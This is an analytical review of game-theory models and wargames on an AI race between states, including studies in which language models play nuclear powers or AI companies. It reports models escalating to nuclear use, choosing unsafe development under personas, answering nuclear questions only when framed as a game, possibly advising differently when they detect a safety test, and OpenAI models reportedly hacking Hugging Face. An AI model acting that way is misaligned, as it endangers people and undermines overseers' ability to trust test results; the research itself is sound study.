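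If *c* is 40, accelerating against a careful rival brings 50, so neither country wants to start. But if one does, the other does better by following, because it gets 20 instead of −10. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one where both stay careful and one where both accelerate, and which one happens depends on what each country expects the other to do. The condition marks the point at which accelerating becomes the best choice whatever the rival does, but two countries can race even when it isn't met.

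They follow each other into a race because the model assumes that one reckless country creates the full danger, so the second adds no danger by joining in. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one. With the numbers above, if the second country's racing added more than 30 to the cost, it would do better to stay careful even if the other country raced.

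An expected loss of 30 is easier to judge when split into the probability of a catastrophe and its size. If accelerating adds ten percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, the catastrophe has to count as a loss of 300, three times the gap between coming first and coming second, before restraint becomes stable. A government that takes extinction seriously would easily put the loss that high, but one that thinks of AI accidents as expensive industrial mishaps would not. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that the two countries are not stuck in a prisoner's dilemma and that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each.

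In a second version of the model, the countries keep investing until AGI arrives, and they earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Let *q* be the chance that AGI arrives in any round, and let *g* be how much more a country earns per round, against a careful rival, by being careful than by accelerating. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, careful development is stable when

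*q* / (1 − *q*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *g*.

When *c* is 20, the expression in square brackets equals 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, *g* has to exceed about 1.1, and if the chance is 50%, it has to exceed 10. Cooperation gets harder as AGI gets closer, and nearly all the exercises in earlier sections take place when AGI is close. If racing also earns more money in the short run, *g* is negative, and careful development is stable only if *c* is large enough to outweigh that short-run gain as well.

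The two countries in this model start level, and the labels "faster" and "slower" describe what they choose. Neither can steal, sabotage or attack. They can accelerate, but that is ordinary competition and doesn't appear on the escalation ladder. The model helps explain why two governments might race, but it can't show which would turn hostile first.

### When sabotage is an option

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, comes closer to the question by letting the United States and China sabotage each other. His first model is another single-round prisoner's dilemma, in which economic growth is highest if both countries cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is for both to sabotage each other.

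Suppose, for example, with invented numbers, that each country gets 10 if neither interferes with the other. Sabotage adds 3 to a country's payoff by improving its relative position, and takes 6 from its rival's. Each country then does better by sabotaging, whether its rival is peaceful (13 instead of 10) or hostile (7 instead of 4). Both therefore choose sabotage and get 7 each.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the prospect of sabotage to stop a dangerous project, perhaps without any sabotage taking place. In a single-round game, nobody can threaten sabotage first and see whether the rival backs down, so players consider only whether immediate sabotage would benefit them.

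Root then adds repeated rounds, preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. In Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, by contrast, patient countries can promise to be careful but threaten to race permanently if the other cheats, and that threat may keep them from cheating. This works only if they can detect cheating, which is harder with covert sabotage than with a treaty that allows inspections.

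In his last version, Root adds the risks that grow as AI spreads, such as misuse and misaligned systems. These risks could create conditions for cooperation to stop proliferation. In both RAND models, a large enough shared danger gives selfish governments a reason to hold back.

RAND's summary of Root's paper mentions no difference in starting position between the two countries. Even if he gave one of them a lead, the single-round result couldn't show who strikes first, because both sabotage at the same time. The version with preemptive strikes might show this if it gave one side a better reason to go first.

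### Giving one side a head start

A small change to the model of Abraham and colleagues shows the effect unequal positions can have. Suppose *A* stays at 110 and *B* at 10, *c* is 25, and the leader has a 70% chance of coming first if both countries go at the same pace. If only the leader accelerates, its chance rises to 90%. If only the laggard accelerates, the laggard's chance rises from 30% to 60%.

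Accelerating alone raises the leader's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. That gain is worth 20, which is less than the 25 it would lose from the added danger. The laggard's chance would rise by 30 points, which is worth more than the loss. So the laggard accelerates first, and the leader follows because the danger now exists anyway. The leader gains less from accelerating because it was already likely to win. These figures are invented, and a leader with far more chips might gain more from accelerating than the laggard could.

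*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race to superintelligence between a frontrunner country and a laggard, each of which either races or pauses. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing slows a country down, but a frontrunner with a large lead may still win. The result depends on the size of the lead, the advantage of winning, the severity of a catastrophe and the level of confidence that superintelligence is possible.

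The model has four outcomes. If a catastrophe looks bad enough, both countries pause. If it looks less bad and the two are nearly level, both race. In between, either a shared pause or a shared race can be stable, depending on trust. Being ahead matters most in the fourth outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The frontrunner expects to win even if it is careful, so it pauses, while the laggard sees a small chance to overtake and races.

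This differs from the altered RAND model, where the leader joins the race once the laggard has started. The difference depends on whether the leader's own haste adds danger. If it does, a leader who is likely to win anyway has a reason to stay careful. But if the laggard has already made the world as dangerous as it can be, the leader's caution doesn't make anyone safer.

In this model, pausing is also attractive under more conditions when players are unsure whether superintelligence is possible. Exercises that assume from the start that it is possible may therefore make racing more likely.

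| Model | Starting positions | Choices that matter here | First hostile act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Equal | Develop carefully or accelerate | None possible |
| Root, single round | No difference mentioned in RAND's summary | Cooperate or sabotage | Both at once |
| Roussel and colleagues | Frontrunner and laggard | Race or pause | None possible |
| Patell and Guest | State A will soon gain a decisive advantage | B may attack, and A may later exploit its advantage | B's attack, or A's exploitation if B waits |

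The laggard in Subversion is reckless, but it hasn't attacked anyone. The paused frontrunner has no way to stop the laggard in the model, so what it would do next is an open question. A government that has accepted a delay for safety and then watches a rival use it to catch up has an obvious motive for sabotage.

Patell and Guest's model includes a war, and the order of moves determines who can start it. State A first sends a signal, which might be a public promise of restraint. State B sees the signal and decides whether to attack, which would end the game. If B waits, A gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to exploit it. A's gain from exploiting it depends on its type of government and the signal it sent, so a promise could make aggression less attractive.

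Before A has its advantage, only B, the laggard, can attack. The fear that drives B is reasonable under the model's assumptions, but A might also have a reason to strike in those months, for instance to stop B from closing the gap. The game doesn't let A do that or respond to an attack, so a raid on A's data centres that would lead to a wider war has the same result in the game as one that A would accept without retaliating.

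## Wargames in which language models play the states

Researchers can have language models such as ChatGPT play the governments in a wargame. This keeps much of the control that game theory gets by replacing players with equations, but researchers can still see the arguments that lead to each decision. According to *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), models can play hundreds of games in hours, whereas people need months to play dozens.

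Running more games, though, doesn't make a model any more like a head of government. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, compare this to a butcher's thumb on a scale. Weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a very precise but wrong answer. If a model is unusually quick to attack, a thousand games will measure that habit precisely, but only a comparison with something outside the model can show that it is unusual.

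### How a model plays a country

The design of *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) is typical:

1. Researchers write a prompt for each of six countries, describing its character and aims. One might be a "revisionist" state that wants to change the international order. They leave out real names so that the model doesn't simply act out what it has read about China or Russia.
2. One model plays all six countries. For each, it chooses from a list of 30 actions and writes out its reasoning.
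3. A "world model", which does part of a facilitator's job, sums up what happened. The summary goes into the prompts for the next turn.
4. After 14 turns the game ends and the researchers start again. They ran 30 games with each of three models.

Other designers let the model type any move, as a person could at a tabletop exercise. Some put models and people in the same game. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an AI played Russia against a NATO team in an Arctic conflict, to test whether experts would find its behaviour realistic. An AI agent also played Beijing in the CSIS exercise for members of Congress. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article on the CIA's website, describes a platform on which language models play open-ended wargames and assist human players.

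### A border dispute that stayed peaceful until the goal changed

League and Dawson put two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, into a military crisis over an old border dispute and had AI play both. The two sides staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, although earlier studies had led the researchers to expect escalation. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which tilted the balance in its favour. Both sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

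The second version comes closest to testing whether being ahead or behind matters. Red didn't exploit its advantage, and Blue didn't respond aggressively to losing ground. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. A model that attacks in one game out of four on average would still play three games without attacking 42% of the time.

They suspect that the goal caused the escalation. But their game also differed from earlier studies in letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and they say they can't tell which difference mattered.

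If an instruction to win is also enough to turn a peaceful human player into an attacker, the same people could behave quite differently in Intelligence Rising, which has winners, and in the AI Futures Project's exercise, where players are asked to be realistic.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The most detailed recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The games simulated nuclear crises and did not involve AI development.

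Every turn, each model assessed the situation in writing, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then privately chose its actual move. Both sides moved at once. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each a score, with 450 for the first battlefield use of a nuclear weapon, 850 for a threat of a strategic nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores.

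In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing badly. After one side made a move at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the prospect of sabotage will restrain whoever leads in AI, but these models usually didn't back down from nuclear escalation, which is much worse. This is a reason to doubt that the prospect of sabotage would deter models, though it is weak evidence about governments.

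The level of escalation depended heavily on which models played. In a scenario about defending an ally, Claude and Gemini reached 850 in a 16-turn game. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the same scenario, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and posturing.

Twelve games had a deadline and nine did not. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline (counting both sides of its game against itself) and in all eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000. Claude's median peak score was about 850 with or without a deadline.

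Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, which involved stakes such as a regime's survival or the fear of a first strike. Those stakes alone could have made GPT-5.2 more aggressive. He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stakes, but he thinks the deadline is the likelier cause because the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios.

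One game shows how a deadline and a losing position can together lead to escalation. At turn 11 of 12, Claude was close to total victory and wrote that GPT-5.2's earlier, unexecuted nuclear threat suggested its resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won outright. In another game, about a regime's survival, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on turn 19, just after Gemini had cited GPT-5.2's history of empty threats as a reason to expect a conventional attack.

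A rival's approaching AGI could act like such a deadline. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States would gain a permanent advantage in June, they would have until June to act, and the Americans could infer little about their next move from their restraint up to May. But the last turn in Payne's games was known in advance. A real government would have only rough and disputed estimates of when a rival's AGI would arrive, more like the players of RAND's Breakwater, who don't know when AGI will arrive.

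Payne also wrote scenarios about a rising power and a declining one, which resemble an AI race in which the gap is closing. Both sides gave reasons to escalate. As the rising power, Claude wrote that the chance might not come again, and as the declining power, it wrote that it couldn't risk looking weak. Payne takes this as support for theories of preventive war. But Payne had written into the scenario that the rising power's opportunity might not come again, so the model was partly repeating its instructions.

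His record of moves also needs careful reading because the software occasionally replaced a chosen move with a more violent one, to imitate the confusion of a crisis, and only the side that had made the move knew about the change. Both times that GPT-5.2 started an all-out nuclear war, it had chosen something less extreme, so counting only the moves that took effect would wrongly blame it for both wars. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike.

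### Earlier models, other roles and other languages

League and Dawson's expectations came partly from a study of older models. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in games among eight countries. The games began in peace, with an invasion or with a cyberattack. All five models showed some escalation, at moments that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons, and some of the reasoning they generated appealed to deterrence or striking first. According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the model that behaved worst was the only one that had not been trained on human feedback, a method that rewards answers people prefer.

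Later work suggests that escalation depends on the role as well as the model. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) cites findings that Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that models were most aggressive when they played the United States. The United States starts ahead in most AI race games, so if a model in that role attacked first, it could look as though the leading state tends to strike first, when the attack only reflected the model's assumptions about the United States.

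The language of the prompt may matter too. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models advised Alpha, a country with nuclear weapons whose rival had none. A launch would win the game without retaliation. The researchers fixed the first nine rounds and asked for a decision in the tenth, so only the language differed. The paper's full title suggests asking in Japanese to avoid a recommendation to strike. Researchers who have a model play both Washington and Beijing in English might therefore get different results if they prompted Beijing in Mandarin.

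Researchers also have to word the question carefully. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons, but all nine answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) raises a related problem. A model that recognises a safety test may give different advice than it would give an official in a crisis.

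### Models in an AI race

The study closest to an AI race with models as players is *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), in which models play competing companies. Each round, they choose between safe development, which moves a company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moves it 1.5. After the fifth round, the race has a 20% chance of ending each round. The company in front at the end wins 100 points, and companies that tie share them. Each company also earns a few points per round, with more for unsafe development.

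Only the winner then risks losing everything. Its chance of doing so is the share of rounds in which it was unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version.

Suppose two companies race for ten rounds and the maximum risk of losing everything is 60%. If both are always safe, they tie with 60 points each. If only one is unsafe, and only once, it wins the whole prize and finishes with 111.4 points, but it has a 6% chance of losing everything, so it averages about 105. The other company, now half a step behind, can draw level by being unsafe once too, which gives it a reason to copy its rival.

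This game can show whether models take more risks when they are behind, but not who escalates first, because players can't steal, sabotage or attack. Pham and colleagues studied risk-taking in races among three to five companies. They also added a persona to the prompt, describing the company's executive as anything from very cautious to very willing to take risks.

| Model and persona | Unsafe when leading | Unsafe in the middle | Unsafe when last |
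|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no persona | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking personas | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no persona | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, cautious personas | 3.3% | 1.5% | 0% (only nine decisions) |

Without a persona, GPT-5-nano was more reckless when it was behind, as people were in an earlier experiment with a two-player version of the game. With a risk-seeking persona, it was more reckless when it was ahead. Pham and colleagues doubt that leading made the model reckless. Unsafe work moves a company forward faster, so the companies that had already taken the most risks tended to be in front. This would also make leaders look more reckless in the first row, so the figures there may understate the effect of being behind. But companies tied for first all count as leaders, including every company in the first round, so a habit of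 starting cautiously would make leaders look safer.

For GPT-5.4-nano, position made almost no difference. The persona swung its behaviour from hardly ever unsafe to almost always unsafe.

The models also differed widely in the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 22%, while the Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People averaged 56%, but they varied much more from person to person than any one model did from game to game.

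It is also unclear how well models follow such games. When Pham and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, about the race, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state after a move only 22% of the time. If a model can't tell whether it is ahead, the game can't show how being ahead affects its choices. Larger models may do better, but a game with dozens of moves and secret actions is much harder to follow.

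The four main studies give only partial answers to whether escalation depended on being behind, on a deadline or on the model:

| Study | Being behind | A deadline | The model used |
|---|---|---|---|
| League and Dawson | No attack when Red gained an advantage, in a few runs | Not tested | Not tested |
| Payne | Some losing models made extreme moves near the end | Large effect on GPT-5.2 and little on Claude, but the scenarios differed too | Large effect |
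| Rivera and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | All escalated, but not equally |
| Pham and colleagues (unsafe work only) | Some effect on GPT-5-nano, almost none on GPT-5.4-nano | No known end | Large effect |

### Where the escalation comes from

Payne thinks the differences lie largely in the models and their training. He suspects that human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a strong preference for restraint, which a deadline could overcome, though he can't check this without access to OpenAI's training. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, put more weight on the text that models are trained on. Classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials discuss their doubts in private, and few of those discussions reach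 the training data.

If that is right, a model playing an AI race would have been trained on a good deal of writing about preventive attack and stolen model weights. It might steal the weights because *AI 2027* has China do so. League and Dawson saw something like this in their games about the Napoleonic Wars, in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier.

But training data can't be the whole explanation, because League and Dawson's players stayed peaceful until Red got a new goal. League and Dawson propose an experiment to separate the possible causes, using one fixed version of a model and one scenario. Some games would give the model a goal and others would let it set its own. Within each group, some games would offer a menu of moves and others would use free text. They estimate this would take a few hundred runs. Later experiments would test how far a scenario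 has to depart from history before a model stops reciting it, and whether the results hold for other models.

To study an AI race, a researcher could keep the model, goal and moves fixed and vary only whether the country is ahead and whether it knows when its rival will reach AGI. None of the studies above did this. Such an experiment would be cheap to run, but would show only what causes models to attack.

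Panda and Reddie consider games between models a category error if the aim is to understand human wars, because wargames exist to study human judgement. League and Dawson agree that we mostly learn about models from these games, but they don't think this makes the games less worthwhile, because they expect teams of people and AI to make many future decisions. If an American president asks a model whether to bomb a Chinese data centre, it matters a lot whether the model tends to say yes.

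### When the referee is a model too

Matlin and Riedl (2026) argue in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that the results should not be used in policy yet. They name five ways in which open-ended games with language models can go wrong: decision laundering (presumably using a game to make a decision look better founded than it is), adjudication opacity (rulings that nobody can check), role collapse (models that stop playing their part), escalation through adjudication, and a failure of strategic imagination (options that no model thinks of).

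Escalation introduced by the adjudicator matters most for determining who attacks first. Matlin and Riedl point out that a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what then happens in the game. Suppose a model playing China orders a quiet intrusion into an American lab's network. The adjudicating model, writing a dramatic summary, adds that a power failure followed and several people died. The model playing the United States reads this and fires missiles. The game is recorded as Chinese sabotage followed by an American armed attack, although China had only tried to steal something and the adjudicator had invented the deaths.

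Human facilitators can slant a game too, and *Thumb on the scale* (2026) draws on older wargaming research that treats adjudicators as dominant players rather than neutral referees. A model can repeat the same slant in hundreds of games, which would make it look like a robust finding. Researchers could check for this by having several models, or fixed rules, adjudicate the same moves.

Matlin and Riedl want an auditable safety case, a documented argument with evidence that outsiders can check, before anyone uses such a game to inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response. They support using wargames to stress-test AI systems that influence decisions, which is close to what League and Dawson want to do. But Matlin and Riedl would not accept a good wargame result as a safety case.

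### Whether a model can stand in for a person

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever be able to replace people in matrix games, in which players argue for what their actions should achieve. People bring grudges and favourites, forget things in ways nobody fully understands, see winning as survival, and balance their own aims against a general need for stability. She also doubts that a model would keep a secret, and cites the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face as a sign of what AI may do when a task looks impossible.

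Designers can try to imitate some of this. Payne, for example, made his models' memories of older moves fade, except for major betrayals. No model made even a small concession in his 21 nuclear crises, which gives Cohen some support, since a player who cared about survival and stability presumably would have.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tests how the number of powers, the time horizon and communication affect conflict. It avoids the problem by not claiming that models mirror human leaders. League and Dawson answer that people are imperfect players too, because no experiment can control their backgrounds and moods, and that a designer can specify an AI player's background in its prompt.

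Pham and colleagues' results show how hard it is to imitate a particular person with a persona. Human participants took a test of their willingness to take risks before they played, and their scores barely predicted how often they chose unsafe development. Switching a model from the most cautious persona to the most risk-seeking one raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A designer who describes China's leader as "willing to take risks" may intend this as background, but those words could affect who attacks first more than anything that happens in the game.

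## Do players choose as real leaders do?

Pham and colleagues could measure how far language models differ from people because people had played a version of the same game. Nobody can make the same comparison for presidents, because no head of government has played Intelligence Rising and then led a country through a race to AGI. The evidence about external validity, meaning how far a game's results hold for real decisions, is therefore indirect. Some of it comes from comparing different kinds of players, and some from history.

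### The case for games as evidence

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, defend wargames as a way to study how governments decide. They rest the defence on ecological validity, the extent to which people behave in a test as they would in the world. They think games do better on this than surveys, for four reasons:

1. A scenario that lasts for hours absorbs people more than a questionnaire does.
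2. Organisers can invite officials and former officials, who resemble real decision-makers more than the usual survey sample does.
3. Players argue with each other, as a cabinet would.
4. Players face the consequences of what they chose.

Few AI race exercises have all four advantages. RAND's committees never learn what their advice led to, and few players of Intelligence Rising have worked in a government.

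For some questions, there is also no better evidence than games. Panda and Reddie point out that strategists have relied on gaming because no war between nuclear-armed states has been fought with nuclear weapons. A race to AGI has no precedent either. Panda and Reddie add that when people play a game only once or twice, its value lies largely in how and why they made their decisions. Players may discount a piece of intelligence, or talk each other into or out of an attack, and a good discussion afterwards brings this out.

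Lin-Greenberg and colleagues recommend games more for explaining why something happened than for predicting what will happen. Rachel Tecott of the US Naval War College doubts that explanation and prediction can be separated so neatly. In her review of their article (Tecott 2022, *Article Review 157*), she asks whether a researcher who has learned what causes a behaviour could also say when it is more likely. She means probabilistic predictions, based on a well-designed game that many groups have played.

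Her point matters here because a game could support the causal claim that falling behind makes people more willing to attack, but no game can support with much confidence a prediction about one government, such as "China will attack if it falls behind." Evidence for the causal claim should still change how likely we think a Chinese attack is.

### What players don't risk

Tecott's main doubt is about stakes. A designer can confront players with the results of their decisions, but if those results include destroyed cities and millions of deaths, she thinks it is a leap to assume that players would think as policymakers do under such stress. Players go home afterwards, usually with no damage to their careers.

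Players don't face the real consequences of an attack, which could make them too aggressive, as people often assume, or too calm. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981, Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and that another Holocaust would have followed. Someone playing Begin can repeat this argument but probably can't feel the fear, and in most theories, that kind of fear drives preventive attacks. The missing stakes therefore make the results less reliable, but we don't know in which direction to correct for them.

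Most games also have few groups. Tecott adds that players choose within one particular path to war, and their choices may not carry over to a different one. The same people could behave differently in an AI race that opens with a stolen model than in one that opens with a Chinese spending plan.

She also advises against using games for questions that real-world data can answer. Some such data exist on whether states attack a rival that is about to get a decisive weapon.

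### Officials and students

The best evidence on how senior officials play comes from the Cold War. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, read the declassified records of American political-military games to find out why the players chose not to launch nuclear attacks. According to Jan Ludvik's review (*Article Review 120*, 2019), 26 games were held between 1958 and 1972, against both nuclear and non-nuclear opponents. Senior political and military leaders took part and afterwards explained their choices at length. Censors tended to black out weapons data in the files but left the arguments readable.

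Pauly sorted the players' reasons into five kinds and counted the games in which each came up:

| Reason for not using nuclear weapons | Games in which players gave it |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | 12 |
| No military need | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
| Fear of setting a precedent | 1 |

Ludvik thinks roughly a quarter of Pauly's classifications are debatable. In the game EPSILON 72, for example, players said both that nuclear weapons had no real role in the fighting and that using them might escalate it, but Pauly recorded only fear of retaliation. Errors on that scale could easily change the order of the top three reasons, though they would probably not raise ethics from three games to the level of fear of retaliation.

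These players' restraint matches what real leaders did, since no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the match is only limited evidence that players choose as leaders do, because anyone who always answered "no" would have the same record. A game that pushes players towards using nuclear weapons is a harder test. One such game, DETEX, was designed to make small tactical nuclear weapons as attractive and as safe to use as possible, and the players acting as American policymakers still couldn't see how using them would deter further attacks.

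In the 1960s, students at Stanford University played games similar to those played by officials, and the officials were much more cautious. If this also holds for AI races, students and AI researchers will attack more often in exercises than cabinets would in reality. Intelligence Rising has drawn heavily on both groups for its players.

### Would the same cause move both?

Officials may attack less often than students and still react in the same way to falling behind. Suppose students attack in 40% of games when they are behind and 20% when they are ahead, while officials attack in 25% and 5%. A researcher who studied only students would overestimate how often officials attack, but would be right that being behind adds 20 percentage points to the attack rate.

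Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist, has studied whether elites and ordinary people respond alike in experiments. In 2022 he collected studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on ordinary people and on politicians, civil servants or military officers. Each experiment changed something at random and measured how much people's answers shifted. Kertzer compared the effects of 162 such changes on the two groups. The effects differed significantly in 39 cases (24%), and in only 19 (12%) after he corrected for the false positives expected from so many tests.

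If elites and the public responded alike in experiments, that would support using other players when ministers can't attend a game. But Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that most of the experiments had no clear effect on either group. Only 28 of the changes had a significant effect on the public and only 30 on the elite. If a text about a foreign crisis changes no minds in either group, the two groups will look alike even if they would respond differently to a more persuasive text.

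Guntermann and Lenz then looked only at the changes that had an effect. In 19 of the 30 cases where the elite reacted, its reaction differed from the public's. This 63% probably exaggerates the gap. Elite samples are small, so some of the 30 effects look large by luck, and selecting them favors cases in which luck made the elite look different from the public. Removing placebo and similar tests, then pooling similar results, gave an intermediate figure, with 23% of effects differing after the correction for false alarms.

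Kertzer also compared what elites and the public believe about foreign policy. After he adjusted for factors such as education and age, the correlation between the two groups' attitudes ranged from 0.76 to 0.90, depending on the year. Much of the difference between the groups may come from elites being older and better educated.

Kertzer's collection and the replication don't settle whether players choose as real leaders would in an AI race, because in a survey experiment one person answers one question. Their results do suggest that comparisons within a game, such as between players who are ahead and players who are behind, are more likely to hold for real leaders than raw rates of attack.

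### Experts and language models in the same game

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave human experts and language models the same crisis. The 214 human players had government, military, intelligence or academic backgrounds and played in 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in 2026, when many small Chinese militia vessels were crowding a US aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. In the second move, a new AI-enabled weapon misfired and killed some of the Chinese crew members. China then either escalated or tried to keep things as they were.

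The two moves offered 21 actions in total. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. Overall, the models' choices overlapped a good deal with the experts', but that comparison counts every action equally, and "fire at Chinese vessels" matters more than "conduct foreign intelligence". Human players could likewise agree with real leaders on nearly everything and still differ over when to open fire.

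The models also mostly stated a preference and agreed with each other instead of arguing, even when Lamparth and colleagues told them to disagree more. Telling a model that its players were all strict pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference. All three models are now old, and personas greatly changed the behaviour of the newer models in Pham and colleagues' races, so this insensitivity to personas has probably gone.

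The experts' own choices are more useful here. Teams that acted aggressively in the first move also acted aggressively in the second 94% of the time, compared with 65% for teams that began by trying to calm things down. The experts responded to China's behaviour, but not to how accurate the AI weapon was or how well its crew had trained, both of which Lamparth and colleagues varied. In CSIS's exercise with 29 professionals, too, knowing about the rival's AI made little difference until the fighting became serious.

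### The team with an advantage was the bolder one

A larger experiment did find that technology changed how players acted. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players in 115 teams, at sites including the Naval War College and Harvard, and in Norway and Argentina. Most players were senior professionals, and 71% were American.

Each team played the cabinet of Our State. Its neighbour, Other State, had equal military strength, and both had nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up a revolt in a disputed region and occupied it. In the second, it invaded Our State and prepared its nuclear forces. The organisers randomly varied only what teams were told about hacking. Some teams were told they had a hack that would probably cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Some were told Other State had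 such a hack against them. Teams could be told both, one or neither.

| Team's position | Put nuclear forces on alert, scenario 1 | Used nuclear weapons, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a hack, not vulnerable | 41% | 21% |
| Had a hack, and vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerable, no hack | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, about 9% did, which is only eight or nine teams, and all of them had a hack. If the hack made no difference, the chance that eight such teams would all come from the half that had it is about 1 in 250.

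Teams that knew they were vulnerable mostly became more careful. Many of their players doubted that their weapons would work and didn't want to start a conflict they couldn't finish. Some tried to protect themselves in riskier ways, by letting junior commanders launch without further orders or by handing the launch decision to a machine.

Having a hack had the opposite effect, even though the organisers had described the hack and the vulnerability in almost the same uncertain terms. Players trusted their own hack and played down the enemy's. They also considered hacking less escalatory than bombing, as players of Intelligence Rising did. More than 30% of the teams without a hack wrote one into their plan for the second scenario. Of the 43 teams that planned to disarm Other State, 39 built the plan around a hack, and 19 of those added other kinds of attack.

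In this game, the side with the technical edge was more dangerous and the vulnerable side held back, which seems to count against the theory that the laggard strikes first. But the vulnerable team was already weak and had no reason to think it would be weaker next month, whereas a laggard in an AI race may be strong enough to attack today and expect to be helpless in a year. Here the team with the hack risked losing its advantage, because nobody could say how long the hack would keep working. So the result also fits the idea that people act when they think an opportunity is about to disappear.

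The game had no live opponent and nobody told the teams what their plans achieved, so a team that relied on its hack never found out that the hack had failed. The largest game of this kind therefore lacks the last of Lin-Greenberg and colleagues' four advantages. Schneider and colleagues designed it this way on purpose, for the same reason that CSIS scripted its rival's moves.

The researchers left unequal strength out of the experiment because testing it would have needed many more teams, and asked about it in a questionnaire instead. At least 40% of players said they would have used more cyber operations if Other State had been stronger than Our State, and at least 40% said the same if it had been weaker.

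### Officials who gamed Vietnam

Officials occasionally play out a decision in a game and later face it in reality. In 1964 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff held two games about Vietnam, SIGMA I in April and SIGMA II in September. American teams put North Vietnam under growing military pressure, including bombing, to make it stop supporting the war in the South. The players acting for Hanoi didn't give in. The United States began sustained bombing of the North in March 1965, and the real government in Hanoi didn't give in either.

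In SIGMA I, the players on the American side held back from nuclear weapons, as American presidents did in Vietnam. The only reason Pauly found in the record was that the players saw no military use for the weapons.

The games were a poorer guide to how long the United States would persist. American forces stayed in Vietnam until 1973, under two presidents who each had reasons of pride and politics not to be the one who lost. Players whose side is losing can return to work when the game ends, so it's hard to see how a few days of play could have produced the same persistence.

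The games also didn't change the policy. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, played in the American games of this period, and in February 1965 he recommended sustained bombing of North Vietnam. A government can evidently see a policy fail in a game and still adopt it. So when players come away from an AI race game alarmed, as the facilitators of Intelligence Rising did, this doesn't show that officials who had the same experience would act on it.

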